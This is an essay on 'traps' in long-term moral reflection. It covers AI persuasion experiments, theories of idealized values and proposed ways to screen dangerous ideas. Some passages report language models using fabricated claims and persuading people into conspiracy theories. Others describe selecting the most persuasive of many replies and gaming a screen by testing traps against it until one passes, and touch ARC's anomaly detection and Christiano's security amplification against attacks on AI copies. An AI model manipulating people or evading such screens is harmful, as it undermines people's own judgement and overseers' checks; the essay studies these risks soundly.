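In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became slightly less persuasive, by an amount that could be due to chance. But the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations the researchers could identify, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

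People in these experiments had only minutes and couldn't look anything up, so true claims may fare better in a reflection that lasts for centuries. But more time might not be enough, because values are harder to check than facts about policy. A persuader who produces claims faster than anyone can examine them would also keep that advantage for as long as people kept reading.

Experiments on conspiracy theories also show that AI can move people towards the truth or away from it. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. The effect lasted better than most of the political ones, perhaps because the model could answer the particular evidence each person found convincing. But Hackenburg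 and colleagues also cite 2026 work led by Costello in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

### Moral views and moral conduct

The political experiments may make people look easier to capture than they are, because they test opinions about policies rather than value systems. A person can change her mind about a tax without changing anything she cares about for its own sake. She may also defend her deepest values much harder than an opinion she had barely thought about before a researcher asked for it.

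There is less evidence about moral views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) as showing that AI can change people's moral stance. The paper's title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggests that participants kept some judgement of their own.

Moral arguments can also affect what people do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in 2020 with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned some students to read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discuss it for 50 minutes, and the others to do the same with an article on charitable giving. They then examined receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of meat, and stayed at 52% among the others.

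The effect is notable because it showed up in what the students bought, not just in what they told a researcher they believed. But it was small: meat purchases fell by roughly a seventh, even though many philosophers regard the argument the students met as one of the strongest in applied ethics. So a good, well-known argument can still leave most of its audience eating much as before.

Ethics professors are another test case, since they have considered more value systems than almost anyone. Schwitzgebel's comparisons suggest that on average they behave no better than other professors. Reflection may not affect their conduct, or it may improve some people and help others find excuses for behaving badly. Either way, long exposure to powerful moral arguments has not visibly converted the profession to any one doctrine. However, people who are easily captured by ideas may avoid academic philosophy,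 and ordinary conduct is weak evidence of what someone would do with control over the far future.

### What stronger optimization might change

None of these doctrines, speeches and conversations was viral for most of the people who encountered it. If traps exist for ordinary people, they are probably unlike the ideas that people and current AI systems have produced so far. This is fairly good evidence about ideas that people might come up with unaided, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent AI could find by searching for traps.

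*Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a simple form of such a search, in which an AI can write many candidate replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in the 2025 experiments. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies and the second model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models and about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial ones.

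Choosing among more replies would bring diminishing returns. If the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve, the best of a million is only about three times as far above the average as the best of twelve, so an improvement of 2.3 points would become about 7. Larger models also bring modest gains. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in training adds 1.6 points. They estimate that the most persuasive AI they could assemble from everything they tested would have an effect of about 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at the start. They also mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

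These estimates assume that a stronger persuader would only do more of what current persuaders do. The experiments on vision show why that may be wrong. Gaziv and colleagues used a model of human sight to calculate how to alter each picture, and they would have had almost no success by making twelve random changes and keeping the best. No one has a comparably good model of how people respond to value systems, so no experiment has included an equally direct search for persuasive ones.

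The experiments also had the wrong target for learning about traps. The second model learned to predict what people would believe during the conversation, not a year later. An AI trying to change beliefs permanently might use quite different methods, such as talking to someone every day, becoming a trusted friend, or persuading her to let it filter what she reads. Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effects they found. An AI can easily keep up such contact because, as *Artificial Influence* points out, it doesn't tire and costs less per conversation than a person.

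Researchers could test some of this by following people through months of conversation about minor opinions. They could not ethically test whether an idea suspected of capturing people permanently really does so, because if it did, the volunteers could not be freed from it. A society may therefore have to decide which unfamiliar value systems to let people consider, without ever having measured how persuasive the worst ones are.

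## Telling a trap from an insight

Suppose researchers could ethically run an experiment in which a volunteer considered a new value system, and she adopted it permanently. They would learn that considering the system can lead someone to adopt it for good, but not whether she had fallen into a trap or understood something important. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this question may not always have an answer if idealizing subjectivism is true.

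### Three cases that could go either way

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The book contains no falsehoods or obvious logical errors. Under idealizing subjectivism, her idealized self has the final say, but it's unclear whether that self has read the novel. She could regard the book as brainwashing, or as a more compelling picture of life than her own. She knows she would take the second view after reading it, but that doesn't settle which view is right.

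His next case, which Carl Shulman suggested, is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it usually come to think nothing else is as good, because it sends such strong reward signals to their brains. Travel, good food and love produce the same kind of signals. Someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure might call this an addiction, and the machine's users might reply that she has no idea what she is missing.

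Many idealizing subjectivists say the idealized person must have all the relevant information. Carlsmith thinks such a being would be nothing like him, and he illustrates this with "galaxy Joe", a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world full of light bouncing between microscopic mirror-like machines, which compute something no human has a concept for. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith is more drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously bad mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same enhancement. But Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

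### What makes a value system bad

For moral realists, the novel offers an insight if egoism is true and contains a trap if egoism is false and bad enough, whatever its readers think afterwards. Carlsmith makes a similar point about telling the time. The ideal judge of the time is whoever gets the actual time right, so nobody needs to agree on a method first. A realist can likewise define Neyman's perfect reflective process as one that reaches the moral truth, which makes the process well defined even if nobody knows how to carry it out.

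This is little help in practice. People can test a clock against other clocks, but they have no agreed list of moral truths to test a way of reflecting against. They also can't dismiss galaxy Joe just because his values seem strange, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the moral truth to seem strange too.

Idealizing subjectivists have a harder task, because they think the outcome of reflection makes something valuable for a person, rather than tracking an independent truth. This would cause little trouble if people were like a simple robot with the goal of making paperclips written in one part of its program. Engineers could make the robot more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. But people's beliefs, feelings, habits and wishes are tangled together, and no part of the brain contains a final list of what they value. So a subjectivist can't just ask for reflection that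 improves a person's knowledge and leaves her values alone, because the reflection has to determine what her values are.

The subjectivist can't accept the outcome of just any process, because with enough rewiring, a brain that now cares about friends and justice could come to care only about producing helium. She has to say which processes count.

### Which reflection should count

One approach is to choose the reflection process without consulting the person's own attitudes, and full information looks like the best candidate. It would prevent some mistakes. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If he learned this, he would no longer care about it in the same way.

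Most moral uncertainty may remain even after we learn more facts. A man may believe that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child. He may also believe that the cases don't differ in any relevant way. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and learning more facts may not help him decide which. Subjectivists in particular tend to deny that people can learn what to want for its own sake from facts about the world. If people can't learn this from a little knowledge, it is unclear why they could learn it from complete knowledge.

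The order in which people learn things might also affect which values they end up with. Someone who falls in love with an admirer of the Stoics, moves to a new city with her and makes friends with libertarians may develop values he would not have formed had he met the same ideas ten years later. Two copies of one person might still disagree after both had read every book. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that surroundings could matter too. If people reflected while the rest of the world was paused, they would have no poverty to relieve and no factory farms to close, so they might be less likely to build their lives around doing good.

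Adding requirements such as empathy, a calm mood or a particular voting rule among copies of the person would run into the difficulty that Moorhouse and MacAskill raised. No fact shows why someone's values when calm should count for more than their values when passionate.

Subjectivists could instead use whatever process the person favours. But she may not favour any single process, and then she is like a group that is told to vote by the best method but can't agree on which method is best. This approach also lets her opinions about reflection override all her other attitudes. Suppose she wants a colleague to fail and wishes that she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but the wish and the want are both desires, and subjectivists who take this approach need to explain why one outranks the other.

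It also implies that she can't be mistaken about how to reflect. Some people favour methods that fix their beliefs early or would lead them straight to a dangerous idea. If the method they favour determines what is valuable for them, any values they reach by it are correct by definition, so they can't have been captured by bad ones.

The obvious reply is that these people would choose a better method if they were wiser. This suggests using the process that the idealized person would choose, but nobody can identify that person without already having a process. A subjectivist could try to escape the circle by accepting any process whose outcome approves of that process, but that test is too easy to pass. If a brainwasher makes a woman want only paperclips, she will probably be glad of the brainwashing, because it led her to what she now regards as the right goal. Traps should be especially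 likely to pass this test, because people who never abandon a value system will usually be pleased that they found it.

More checking doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving each step after a thousand years of their own thinking. He wonders why there should be ten copies rather than a hundred, and who checks the checkers. In practice, people have to stop checking at some point, and a good but imperfect method may be far better than none. But the subjectivist wants a process that defines what is valuable, and every process Carlsmith can specify seems to allow mistakes that a longer one would catch.

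These difficulties would matter much less if most reasonable processes reached the same conclusions. Carlsmith thinks they might, and that they would probably agree on at least some things. Hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend the future making helium or eating as many bricks as possible. He could therefore be sure those would be mistakes for him, even if his idealized selves disagreed about galaxy Joe's lights.

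Neyman's definitions need more agreement than this, because they assume that the perfect reflective process would lead each person to a single value system. Suppose that half of the altruist's acceptable reflections would leave her an altruist and half would make her an egoist. Egoism may be worth less than 1% of the ideal by the altruistic half's standard, but it is the ideal by the other half's. Neyman's outside observer can't choose between these standards without using one of their own.

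One possible repair, which Neyman doesn't propose, is to call a value system good only if every acceptable process would rate it at least half as good as its own result, and bad only if every acceptable process would rate it at most 1% as good. Devotion to helium would still be bad. But fewer value systems would count as good, so it would be harder for a majority to become informed, and egoism would be neither good nor bad for this altruist. Somebody would also have to decide which processes are acceptable.

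Some idea may also take over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. A realist can still call that idea a trap, but Carlsmith doubts that a subjectivist can, because on the subjectivist view the values that all of a person's idealized selves share are the ones that count.

He responds by treating every idealized self as a possible adviser and none as the final authority. He imagines a ghost of himself that can visit any place or time with unlimited patience but is not much more intelligent than he is, and he trusts it a great deal. If the ghost started modifying itself and founding civilisations of ghosts, he would trust it less as it became harder to understand. He thinks that at some point he would be creating his values by deciding whom to follow, rather than discovering them. This is a sensible attitude for one person, but it is less comforting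 for a society that wants to keep people away from traps, because it means that whether some value systems are traps is partly up to the people they would capture.

### Deciding before one's values change

Whatever the right theory, the altruist has to decide whether to open the novel while she is still an altruist. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make such decisions in the usual way when they involve certain experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these experiences teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also change their core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time often does both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first effect with Paul's example of durian, a fruit that some people say smells like dead rats. Nobody can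 tell from this description what durian tastes like or whether they would enjoy it.

People normally choose by comparing how much they value the possible outcomes. Before a transformative experience, a person doesn't know how much she would value it, and afterwards she may judge it by different values. Paul proposes that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become. Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024) surveys the long debate this proposal has provoked.

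Paul's proposal gives the altruist a reason to read the novel if she is curious. But it would give her the same reason to consider a trap, since captured people also find out who they become. A captured person will probably never want to change back, whereas someone who dislikes what a new job has made of her can usually look for another.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that people can still choose rationally when they expect their values to change. But they can't do it simply by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) criticizes a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it influenced would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and no errors of reasoning. Suppose a government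 nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting a child, and he comes to love the child and is delighted that the government interfered. The nudge passes the test, but it doesn't seem legitimate.

Pettigrew adapts a stronger example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and any child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love her child so much that she would not swap it for the healthy one she might have had. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but that future gladness is a poor reason to conceive now.

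Regret is equally unreliable as a sign that a change was bad. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book not worth the trouble. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it. She would therefore regret writing the novel even though it would arguably have improved her standards.

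A change can look like the wrong choice even if the person approves of it both before and after. Before having children, a woman might slightly prefer parenthood to a childless life that she would also greatly enjoy. As a parent, she might find her life barely worth living and still think that a life without her child would be worse. She would approve of parenthood at both times, even though she would have enjoyed the childless life far more.

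Pettigrew suggests that a person should choose on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, by taking a weighted average of how much each of them values an outcome. Suppose the man who prefers to stay childless now values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he was a parent. If his present self counts three times as much as his future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. By this rule he should adopt, and Pettigrew accepts that a nudge towards adoption could then be legitimate after all. In Pettigrew's figures for the woman who would be unhappy as a parent, she values parenthood at 128 beforehand but would value it at 12 afterwards. With the same weights, parenthood scores 99, against 120 for a childless life, so she should stay childless.

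Averaging has a worrying result in the case of the egoist novel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the altruist values her life as an altruist at 10 and a life as an egoist at 0, but that as an egoist she would value her new life at 100. With Pettigrew's weights, becoming an egoist scores 25, which is more than 10, so she should read the book. A value system could therefore score higher just by making its converts fervent enough, and a designer of traps might well aim for that. She could avoid this by giving her future self a weight of less than 10%. Pettigrew allows people to give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, but he doesn't require it.

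He does let people ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. A vegetarian, for example, does not have to consult the meat-eater she once was. This exception would protect the altruist if she finds egoism abhorrent, but, like Kripke's resolution, it is equally available to people with false moral beliefs.

Pettigrew did not design his method for this purpose. When he discusses parenthood, he asks only what would be good for the parent, whereas a value system in a long reflection could shape the lives of countless other people. The method also needs an estimate of how much the future self would value things, and no one can supply that estimate for a value system that nobody has yet considered.

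Pettigrew's warning about governments applies more easily. He thinks a government shouldn't settle what people want when they haven't settled it themselves, even if they would approve afterwards. He objects that someone with great power over people's lives would be shaping what they live for. He doesn't base this on autonomy. On a popular account, people are autonomous if they endorse their aims and the way they acquired them, and the man who adopted a child does. A reader could use Pettigrew's objection to judge the egoist novel if she knew that a ruler had commissioned it, but not if a sincere friend had written it.

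### Tests for a legitimate change of values

Shulman suggests that we can also recognise illegitimate influence by asking whether it would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker could have convinced the same audience of anything, the audience has little reason to trust what he convinced them of. Suppose a persuader succeeds with 90% of listeners when he argues for something true, and with 85% when he argues for something false. A listener who initially gave his claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only about 51% after he persuades her.

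People could apply this test by having the same persuader argue for opposing views, so they wouldn't need to know which value systems are good. Language models might look suspicious on this test, since they have talked people out of conspiracy theories in some experiments and into them in others.

The egoist novel would pass the test, because it converts people through what it says about life, and a book in the same style with a different message might convert nobody. The test also casts doubt on some changes that people welcome. Children become attached to whichever town and family they grow up in, but few adults think they should therefore care less about their parents. People usually justify the test by saying that persuasion that works for any message doesn't track the truth. Subjectivists can't say this about values, because they think values have no independent truth to track.

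A reader of Neyman's memo proposed a different test. He thought something is a trap more because people can't get out of it than because it is bad. Researchers might therefore examine someone's brain to see whether others could still get her to abandon a belief. This seems easier than judging whether she adopted it for good reasons, and it doesn't require anyone to know what is valuable.

But insights can be as hard to reverse as traps. Most people who have understood why slavery is wrong could not be argued back into accepting it, and nobody thinks this makes their belief suspect. A strict ban on irreversible changes would probably exclude many of the best value systems, as would refusing to consider anything viral.

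The test also depends on what counts as reversing a change. With sufficiently advanced technology, others could probably rewire anyone's brain, and then no belief would be irreversible. A better test might be whether ordinary experience and argument could still change a person's mind if she had good reason to change it. Someone who opposes slavery might pass, because she can say what would have to be true for her to be wrong. An egoist who had read the novel might pass too, if he still read books by altruists and took them seriously. In that case he might not be captured, and the altruist would risk less by reading the novel.

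The reversibility test is therefore better at detecting whether a value system captures people than whether it is bad. This could still be very useful to a society that is unsure what is good, because people who can leave a bad value system may have time to find out that it is bad.

A third test is whether the earlier self would approve of how the change came about. Pettigrew's character Giang wishes he took things a little less seriously, and expects that he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. If he grows more light-hearted this way, few people would say that Gail had captured him. His case is very different from that of someone who becomes a gambler because a casino designed its machines to exploit him.

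Whether the novel passes depends on how the method is described to the altruist. She probably approves of reading honest books that contain no errors, so the novel passes if the method is described that way. But she would probably reject "reading a book that will make me an egoist". If methods were described by where they lead, people would also reject many insights, because they would judge each change by the values it would replace. If the description leaves out where the method leads, they might approve of a trap because they don't know the outcome.

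People could compromise by choosing a cautious process that they don't expect to change their central convictions. The commenter who worried about a reflection without urgent causes thought this could suit people who are confident about some of their values and unsure about others. They could lose convictions they care about if they deferred completely to a process they poorly understood, while people with few firm convictions would have much less to lose. This is reasonable advice for individuals, but constrained reflection of this kind protects their mistaken certainties as well as their sound ones.

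The three tests are more useful together. People have excellent reason to avoid a method that works with any message, leaves them unable to reconsider and would have horrified their earlier selves. Crude brainwashing does all three. A well-written, honest book could also lead readers to dreadful values, but that method might not work with every message, and a general description of it might not have horrified their earlier selves. Readers would have to check whether they could still reconsider to notice that something was wrong.

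### Comparing AI's influence with public deliberation

Researchers have tried to measure whether influence is good without first agreeing on which opinions are right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens about their opinions and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and take the same survey again.

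Hewitt and colleagues think this process is a good standard because people with opposing views can accept it as fair without agreeing on where it should lead. It also gives participants relevant facts, and they change their minds mainly for reasons they recognise as their own. If AI moves opinions in the same direction as the polls do, that is some evidence that its influence is benign. If it moves them in a very different direction, researchers have reason to investigate.

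The researchers used four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in the United States between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one of twelve topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were not told to persuade anyone. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

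Conversations about the assigned topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political issues and 1.3 points on the chatbot questions. Proposals that gained support in these conversations tended to be the ones that had gained support in the polls. If there were no real connection, an association this strong would appear by chance only about 1 or 2 times in 100. The researchers found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so what people discussed seems to have mattered.

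The six models had very similar effects on participants' opinions, even though participants rated the conversations differently. For example, they found GPT-5 less compelling and enjoyable than the other models. So how much participants liked a conversation was a poor guide to how it influenced them.

The AI conversations and the polls differed in one respect. Participants' opinions were less spread out after the polls, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smaller. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out and the partisan gap had hardly changed. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the issues may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have flattered people by agreeing with them, though they did not test this.

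The study shows that a measure of this kind is possible, but its favourable result is limited. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that two processes can move average opinion in the same direction for different reasons. An average could also look healthy even if a few people changed their minds in alarming ways. The polls are imperfect too, because someone has to choose the briefing materials, and other cultures may have different ideas about good deliberation. AI might sometimes give people better information than a poll did, and the benchmark would then count its influence as worse. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train models to match the polls and recommend examining large disagreements one by one.

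A deeper limitation of the method is that it needs a group of people who have already deliberated about the same question, so some people have to consider a new value system first. If they all read the egoist novel, discussed it carefully and became egoists, their conversion would become the benchmark for everyone else. One way around this would be to judge how an idea persuades people by examining a simulated person's reasoning before any real person encounters it.

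## Screening ideas before people consider them

Screening means judging whether an idea is safe to consider before exposing people to it. Neyman's two goals seem to require this. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* sketches some ways to do it, and the memo's readers and other writers on AI safety have suggested more. All of these are still only proposals, and some depend on technology that doesn't exist.

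### How accurate a screen has to be

This example, which is not Neyman's, uses invented numbers to show what a screen has to achieve. Suppose that out of 10,000 value systems, 10 are good and 100 are traps, and whichever kind a person meets first determines how she ends up. Without a screen, she meets a good system first only 9% of the time (10 out of 110). A screen that stops 99% of the traps and, by mistake, half of the good systems lets through five good systems and one trap, so she meets a good one first 83% of the time (5 out of 6).

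A screen that blocked ideas based only on how viral they are would do much worse. Neyman expects the best value systems to be viral too, so such a screen might stop 95% of the good ones along with 99% of the traps. Her chance of meeting a good system first would then be 33%.

| Screen | Good systems let through | Traps let through | Chance of meeting a good system first | Proposals needed to inform a majority | People who have met no trap by then |
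|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 9% | 693 | 0.1% |
| Accurate | 50% | 1% | 83% | 1,386 | 87% |
| Reacts to virality | 5% | 1% | 33% | 13,863 | 25% |

(The last two columns assume that people go on considering new systems after a trap captures them.)

A screen multiplies the odds of meeting a good system before a trap by the ratio of the share of good systems it lets through to the share of traps it lets through. These odds start at 1 to 10. The accurate screen has a ratio of 50, which raises them to 5 to 1. A screen that stopped 99% of good systems and 99% of traps would have a ratio of 1, so people would only wait longer for the same odds. Milton made a similar point in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 protest against a law that required a licence for every printed book. He called a law frivolous if it restrains things that work "uncertainly and yet equally" towards good and evil.

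These figures assume that nobody designs traps to get past the screen. Someone with a private copy of the accurate screen could test a hundred traps on it, expect about one to pass, and release only that one. If every trap in circulation came from such a designer, the screen would stop none of them and still stop half of the good systems. A person would then meet a good system first only 5% of the time, which is worse than having no screen. The operators therefore have a strong reason to keep the screen secret, but secrecy makes it harder for others to check their work.

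### Watching a simulated person

Neyman's first proposal borrows from mechanistic anomaly detection, a line of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever a camera shows a clean room. It can clean the room or tape a photograph of a clean room over the lens. The camera records the same thing in both cases, so researchers hope to tell them apart by examining the robot's neural network to check whether the robot earned the reward in the usual way.

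Neyman would treat a human brain like that network. An AI would present a new value system to a detailed simulation of a person and examine her internal state as she became convinced. If she had followed an argument that seemed sound to her, the AI would pass the value system on to real people. If considering it had triggered something like a security flaw in her brain, the AI would flag it and nobody else would see it.

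One reader of the memo doubted that this would work, because there are too many possible values for anyone to list in advance the valid ways of coming to hold one. A short list would exclude good systems that people reach in new ways, and a list long enough to admit those systems would probably also admit traps. The reader therefore thought the screen would be subject to the same tension between exploration and virality as the people it was meant to protect.

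Anomaly detection partly avoids this objection, since it compares a new case with ordinary ones and doesn't need a list. But it might have flagged the first people to conclude that animal suffering mattered, who may have reached that view in a way quite unlike how they had acquired their other values. It could also miss bad reasoning that is common. People often adopt values because they admire someone or want to belong, and a trap that worked through these motives would look normal. To catch it, someone would first have to remove the unsound cases from the comparison set, which would require knowing what counts as a good reason. It isn't enough that an argument seemed sound to the person who accepted it, because a wrong argument can seem sound too.

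The technique is also far from ready to use on brains. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC describes extending its work from multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, to transformers, the kind behind today's language models, as a task it could give to an academic. ARC also admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". It usually says that researchers should never assume a system's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour they have seen. This rule is a good reason not to settle for a less demanding screen that only records whether simulated people changed their minds, because such a screen might catch every trap in a test and still miss a new one.

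The simulated person has no protection. She considers the value system in full, so if it is a trap, it will probably capture her. If simulated people have experiences and interests of their own, the screen protects some people by letting others be captured. Neyman's definition of being informed explicitly covers AIs and other entities, so simulated people might also count towards the two goals. The operators could delete her and restart from a copy saved before the test, but whether this would undo the harm or kill one person and create another is the sort of moral question the reflection is supposed to answer. A cruder simulation might have no experiences, but it might also react differently from a real person.

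The screener is at risk too. A human screener who asked why the simulated person was convinced would read the same considerations that convinced her. The operators could limit the output to "pass" or "fail", but then nobody could check the verdict. An AI screener may not be safer because, as Christiano points out, inputs that make people behave badly would also affect a system that had learned to imitate them well. A harmful idea would have fewer ways to influence an AI that only compared patterns of brain activity and didn't weigh any arguments.

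Milton saw the same difficulty with human censors. He thought learned readers were the first to pick up errors from books and then spread them to everyone else. Censors have to be learned and read everything, so he asked how anyone could trust them without supposing they were infallible and incorruptible.

### Proving a property without revealing the doctrine

Neyman credits MacAskill with suggesting something like a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, Bob is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to him. Alice says that one is red and the other green, but she doesn't want to tell him which is which. Bob puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks Alice whether he swapped them. She will always be right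 if the colours differ, but otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

In Neyman's version, Alice and Bob agree that a good value system should have a certain property. Alice says she has found a system that has it. Bob can't tell whether she is being honest or whether a viral system has captured her and she wants to pass it on. So he asks for a zero-knowledge proof that her system has the property, which he can check without seeing the system. Alice would first need to commit to the exact text of her system, using the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, so that she couldn't swap it later.

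Cryptographers can construct such proofs, under standard assumptions, for any claim that has a reasonably short proof a computer could check. Bob and Alice therefore have to state the property formally. If Alice's value system were a program that ranked outcomes, she could prove that it ranked a world without slavery above the same world with slavery in each of 10,000 described cases, but she couldn't prove that it would make people's lives go well, because nobody knows how to state that in a form a computer can check.

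A trap may have the agreed property too. A value system could give the right answer in all 10,000 cases and still recommend something monstrous in a case not on the list, much as the suffering in Armstrong's siren world is hidden where people don't look. With the invented percentages above, if every good system and half of the traps had the property, the proof would raise the chance of meeting a good system first from 9% to 17%. Anyone designing a trap for Bob would make sure it had the property.

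Alice and Bob might do better by combining this method with the simulated person. The property could be "the screening program passes this value system", which is a formal claim about what a program does. Alice could run the program herself and prove the result, so the operators would never have to see the value system. But she would need a copy of the program, which would let her try one trap after another until one passed.

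Neyman also mentions zero-knowledge *arguments*, which are reliable only if whoever gives them has limited computing power. Bob should be wary of these if Alice is a superintelligent AI.

Even with a perfect proof, Bob still hasn't seen the value system. To live by it himself, he has to read it, which exposes him to the same risk of capture as anyone else who considers it. Until he does, he isn't informed in Neyman's sense. He could avoid capture by asking an AI to read the system and act on it for him, but he would then be committing himself to values he had never seen. The proofs seem more useful for choosing which of many proposals deserve a closer and riskier look.

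### Listening only to systems that allow more listening

Another reader of the memo suggested qualifying the duty to listen so that people should consider a value system if and only if it endorses that duty. They would cultivate an "allergy" to any system that forbids them to keep listening. They might still adopt some bad, very persuasive systems, but they would keep hearing alternatives and could leave. The rule thus makes people less likely to keep a bad system, though no less likely to accept one in the first place.

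This proposal takes by far the least effort to apply. People need to find out whether a movement's members read its critics, and they can often do this without studying its doctrine or simulating anyone. The rule also excludes the simplest kind of trap Neyman describes, a value system under which believers must not consider any others.

The reader who proposed the rule suspected that subtler traps would get past the allergy, and wondered what they might be. One possibility is a doctrine that praises listening but teaches that only people who have overcome certain faults can judge its rivals fairly. Its believers would keep putting off listening because they never felt ready. Several almost identical doctrines could also recommend listening to one another, which would satisfy the rule without exposing anyone to a real alternative. Or a doctrine might leave people free to listen but destroy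 their interest in doing so, as with users of Shulman's bliss machine, who can hear about other good things whenever they like but no longer care to.

A doctrine could keep its followers sincerely open to new ideas and still do lasting damage if it required them to commit all their resources to an irreversible project. They could change their minds afterwards, but they would have no resources left to act on their new views. Such a doctrine wouldn't be a trap in Neyman's sense, because people could abandon it, but it would pass a screen that checked only for openness.

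The rule could also exclude good value systems. Anscombe refused to treat the execution of innocent people as an open question, so a strict version would exclude her ethics. A more lenient version could allow a system to treat a few questions as closed, but someone would have to decide which ones. If half of the traps and 10% of the good systems forbid further listening, the rule would raise the chance of meeting a good system first from 9% to about 15%. That gain is worth the small effort, but it wouldn't last long once designers of traps knew about the rule, because they could easily add a passage praising open-mindedness. The behavior of a doctrine's followers is better evidence than its texts' recommendations, but this evidence takes time to collect and doesn't exist for a new doctrine.

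### Sending volunteers first

A society could also let a few volunteers consider each new value system while everyone else waited. A small group would be enough to detect virality. If 20 people each have at least an even chance of adopting a system, the probability that fewer than five adopt it is below 1%. Finding out whether they have adopted it permanently would take much longer.

But volunteers would also adopt a good viral system, so a society that rejected everything most of its volunteers adopted would be using the screen that reacts to virality, with its 33% chance of success. To do better, the rest of the society would have to judge the converts' reasons or find out whether the converts could still change their minds.

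Many volunteers would permanently lose their former values in gaining this knowledge. Each trap would capture more than ten of its 20 volunteers on average, so 100 traps among 10,000 proposals would capture more than a thousand people. A society of billions might accept this if the volunteers understood the risk. But the captured volunteers would probably want to spread their new beliefs, so the rest of society would have to learn what had happened to them without letting them explain those beliefs.

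It is hard to say who should volunteer. Experts may be at greater risk than other people. Milton thought that books of religious controversy were more dangerous to learned readers than to ignorant ones, and he mentions the theologian Arminius, who he says was won over by an anonymous tract from Delft that he had set out to refute. Fantl also holds that a lack of expertise can protect people. But if non-experts are safe because they don't fully understand a system, their reactions don't show how it would affect people who do.

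The volunteers should also differ from one another. Christiano discusses an argument that would turn him against his colleagues, and observes that ten copies of him would all fall for it. A larger panel protects against random individual failures, but it adds little when its members share a weakness.

### Splitting an idea into small pieces

Christiano's own solution is to limit what each person sees. In *universality and security amplification*, he sets out a method for making AI systems secure, with copies of himself as the example. Each copy behaves cooperatively unless someone sends it an "attack", a series of messages that makes it stop. He wants to combine the copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them:

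1. A copy receives a question without having to read all of it. It handles some parts only as labels for material that other copies hold.
2. It breaks the question into simpler ones and passes them on, and other copies do the same.
3. When a question is too simple to break down further, a copy answers it directly.
4. The copies combine the answers, step by step, into an answer to the original question.

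The group is safer than its members if everything a member has to look at all at once is simpler than the simplest message that can corrupt one person. Christiano would then build groups out of these groups, and so on, until any successful attack would be too complex for anyone to find.

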